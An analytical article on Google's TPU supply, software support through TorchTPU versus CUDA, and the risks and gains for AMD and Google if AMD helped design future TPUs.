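Extra volume may matter more than price while chips are scarce. Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs had sold out, and customers who need computing power immediately may take whatever is available. Google is short of computing power too. It launched its Gemini 4 Argon model under compute constraints and planned to rent more outside capacity in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to Statementdog, Google gives its own frontier AI work priority for TPUs, so outside customers are the most likely to benefit from a larger supply.

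Additional design partners increase that supply only when they bring scarce packaging, wafers or memory. Nvidia has an advantage in securing these because it orders so much. Its supply commitments rose 63% in a single quarter in 2025, according to Alpha Spread. Rijo counted $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's October filing, but that total includes servers, electricity and video rights, so it can't be compared directly with Nvidia's. Google clearly has enough money to reserve capacity, and the harder problem is that suppliers may already have promised it to other customers.

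Google also needs data centers and power to run its TPUs, and adding another design partner provides neither. Patel and colleagues identified power as Google's main bottleneck in 2025 and said it could take Google up to three years to sign a contract with a new data center company. Selling TPUs helps because the customer finds the data center. Google also guarantees the rent of smaller cloud companies that host TPUs, which makes it easier for them to borrow. Its guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment had reached $98.5 billion by October 2026. Nvidia has made it harder for Google to find hosts by investing in many of the specialized cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which gives them a reason to avoid competing chips.

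### Would more chips in parallel help?

Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, came close to Nvidia's H100 in peak speed but arrived two years later. Ironwood nearly matched Nvidia's Blackwell and became generally available a year after it. Google halved the delay while Broadcom was still its main partner, so the improvement isn't evidence for using several vendors.

Working on more designs at once could shorten the delay further or let Google sell a chip for a job that Nvidia's chips do less well. The first real test is the 8i, which Ibarra and colleagues expect to be competitive with Vera Rubin, though they had not yet benchmarked it. Nvidia can adapt one GPU to many jobs through software, whereas Google has to predict years ahead which specialized chips customers will want.

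Every additional chip design needs software too. In one optimization that Ibarra and colleagues describe, engineers made text generation on a small model 49% faster by changing the size of the data blocks that an Ironwood processes at a time. The best block size depends on the chip's memory, and the 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as the 8t. With four kinds of TPU and ten popular models, Google would have 40 combinations to test and possibly tune.

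The work doesn't grow quite that fast, because Google writes one compiler for the whole TPU family and engineers can reuse much of their low-level code. The TPU 8tx also uses the same silicon as the 8t. A hybrid with CPU cores in the package would take more work to support, since Google would have to decide which code runs on those cores and customers might have to rewrite their training programs to benefit.

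### CUDA and TorchTPU

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming GPUs. Researchers have written a huge number of libraries for it, so a new model usually runs well on Nvidia's chips the day it comes out. Most of these researchers work in PyTorch, an open-source framework, while Google built its TPU software mainly around its own framework, JAX.

Poor PyTorch support on TPUs has already lost Google a customer. From 2020 to 2023, some teams at Meta ran PyTorch on TPUs through a conversion layer. Patel and colleagues say it worked poorly, few others at Meta adopted it, and Meta canceled the contracts. A later system, TorchAX, intercepted each PyTorch operation and translated it into JAX. Developers no longer had to rewrite their models, but the translation layers caused new problems.

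TorchTPU, which SemiAnalysis used for its benchmark, makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. Developers can send data to it with the same kind of command they use for a GPU, run operations one at a time to find mistakes, and then have Google's compiler turn the whole model into efficient TPU code. Developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving open models, can reuse more of their existing code. In early September 2026, TorchTPU was still in private beta, and Google planned to open-source it in mid-October.

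Running models efficiently on TPUs still takes specialists. Ironwood multiplies numbers in grids 256 cells wide. If a model's attention layers use vectors of 128 numbers, half the grid multiplies zeros during attention calculations. With 64 numbers, as in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, three quarters does. GPUs work in smaller blocks and waste much less. Engineers can get a well-matched model running efficiently on TPUs in weeks, but a badly matched one needs new low-level code first. Optimizing the single model in the benchmark took hundreds of engineering hours.

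The largest customers can afford this. If Anthropic spent $100 million a year on TPU programmers and saved 20% on $10 billion of computing (invented figures), it would come out $1.9 billion ahead. At the same rate, a company that spends $10 million on computing would save $2 million, enough for only a few engineers. CUDA therefore does more to keep smaller customers with Nvidia than to keep the labs that place the biggest orders. TorchTPU could lower the cost of switching for smaller customers, but Google would need it just as much if Broadcom still designed every TPU.

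### What AMD would gain and risk

AMD sells Instinct accelerators, which compete with both Nvidia's GPUs and TPUs. Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity weeks before the rumor that AMD was helping with a TPU. If the rumor is true, AMD is competing with Google to supply Anthropic, Google's largest TPU customer, while working on a chip that Google may sell to Anthropic.

AMD could still profit from helping Google design TPUs. If it earned $10,000 on each Instinct GPU and $5,000 on each TPU, it would gain as long as fewer than half of those TPUs replaced an Instinct. If it only licensed a circuit block for $200 a chip, it would lose money once more than 2% of the TPUs replaced an Instinct.

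Customers looking for an alternative to Nvidia are likely to compare TPUs directly with AMD's Instinct accelerators, so TPUs may not mostly replace Nvidia's accelerators, even though Nvidia sells far more of them than AMD. Software makes this competition harder for AMD. Ibarra and colleagues describe AMD's launch-day support in vLLM and SGLang as passable and expect TPUs to have launch-day support soon. They also think Google has a much stronger culture of software testing. If they are right, TorchTPU will threaten AMD's place as the main alternative to Nvidia before it threatens Nvidia itself.

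However, AMD can't prevent this by refusing to help, because Google would probably build a tenth-generation TPU with Broadcom or MediaTek anyway. AMD should therefore count only the Instinct sales it would lose because its involvement made the TPU better or more plentiful. That number could be small, and the TPU income would protect AMD if customers turned away from Instinct.

AMD has less reason to take on TPU design work while its own products are selling well. Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans)* (2026) summarized AMD's August outlook as data center sales doubling and then more than doubling again by 2027. AMD expected a gross margin of about 56% for the third quarter, close to the estimated margin on Broadcom's custom accelerators. As a newcomer, AMD would probably have to charge less than Broadcom to win a TPU project, which could lower its average margin. The project could also take engineers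 away from Instinct.

### What Google would risk

The main risk for Google is that AMD would learn Google's TPU plans two or three years before launch. A partner that lays out the whole chip has to know its memory capacity, power use and network links. If AMD learned that a v10 chip would have 400 GB of memory, for example, it could plan an Instinct GPU with 500 GB, or cut prices when the TPU was released. A confidentiality agreement can stop engineers from handing over documents, but it is harder to stop executives from acting on what they know.

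Google already accepts some risk of this kind. Broadcom works for Meta and OpenAI, and Nvidia has invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek. AMD designs console chips for both Sony and Microsoft, which suggests that it can keep competing customers' secrets, but it doesn't sell a console of its own. It does sell general-purpose AI accelerators that compete with the TPU, unlike Broadcom and MediaTek, so it would have a more direct reason to misuse what it learned.

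If Google bought only a finished CPU chiplet, AMD would need to know the connection's speed and the power and space available, but not how the TPU's compute dies work. It would still need to know roughly how many chiplets Google wanted and when. From that, AMD, a competitor, could learn a good deal about how many hybrid TPUs Google planned to make.
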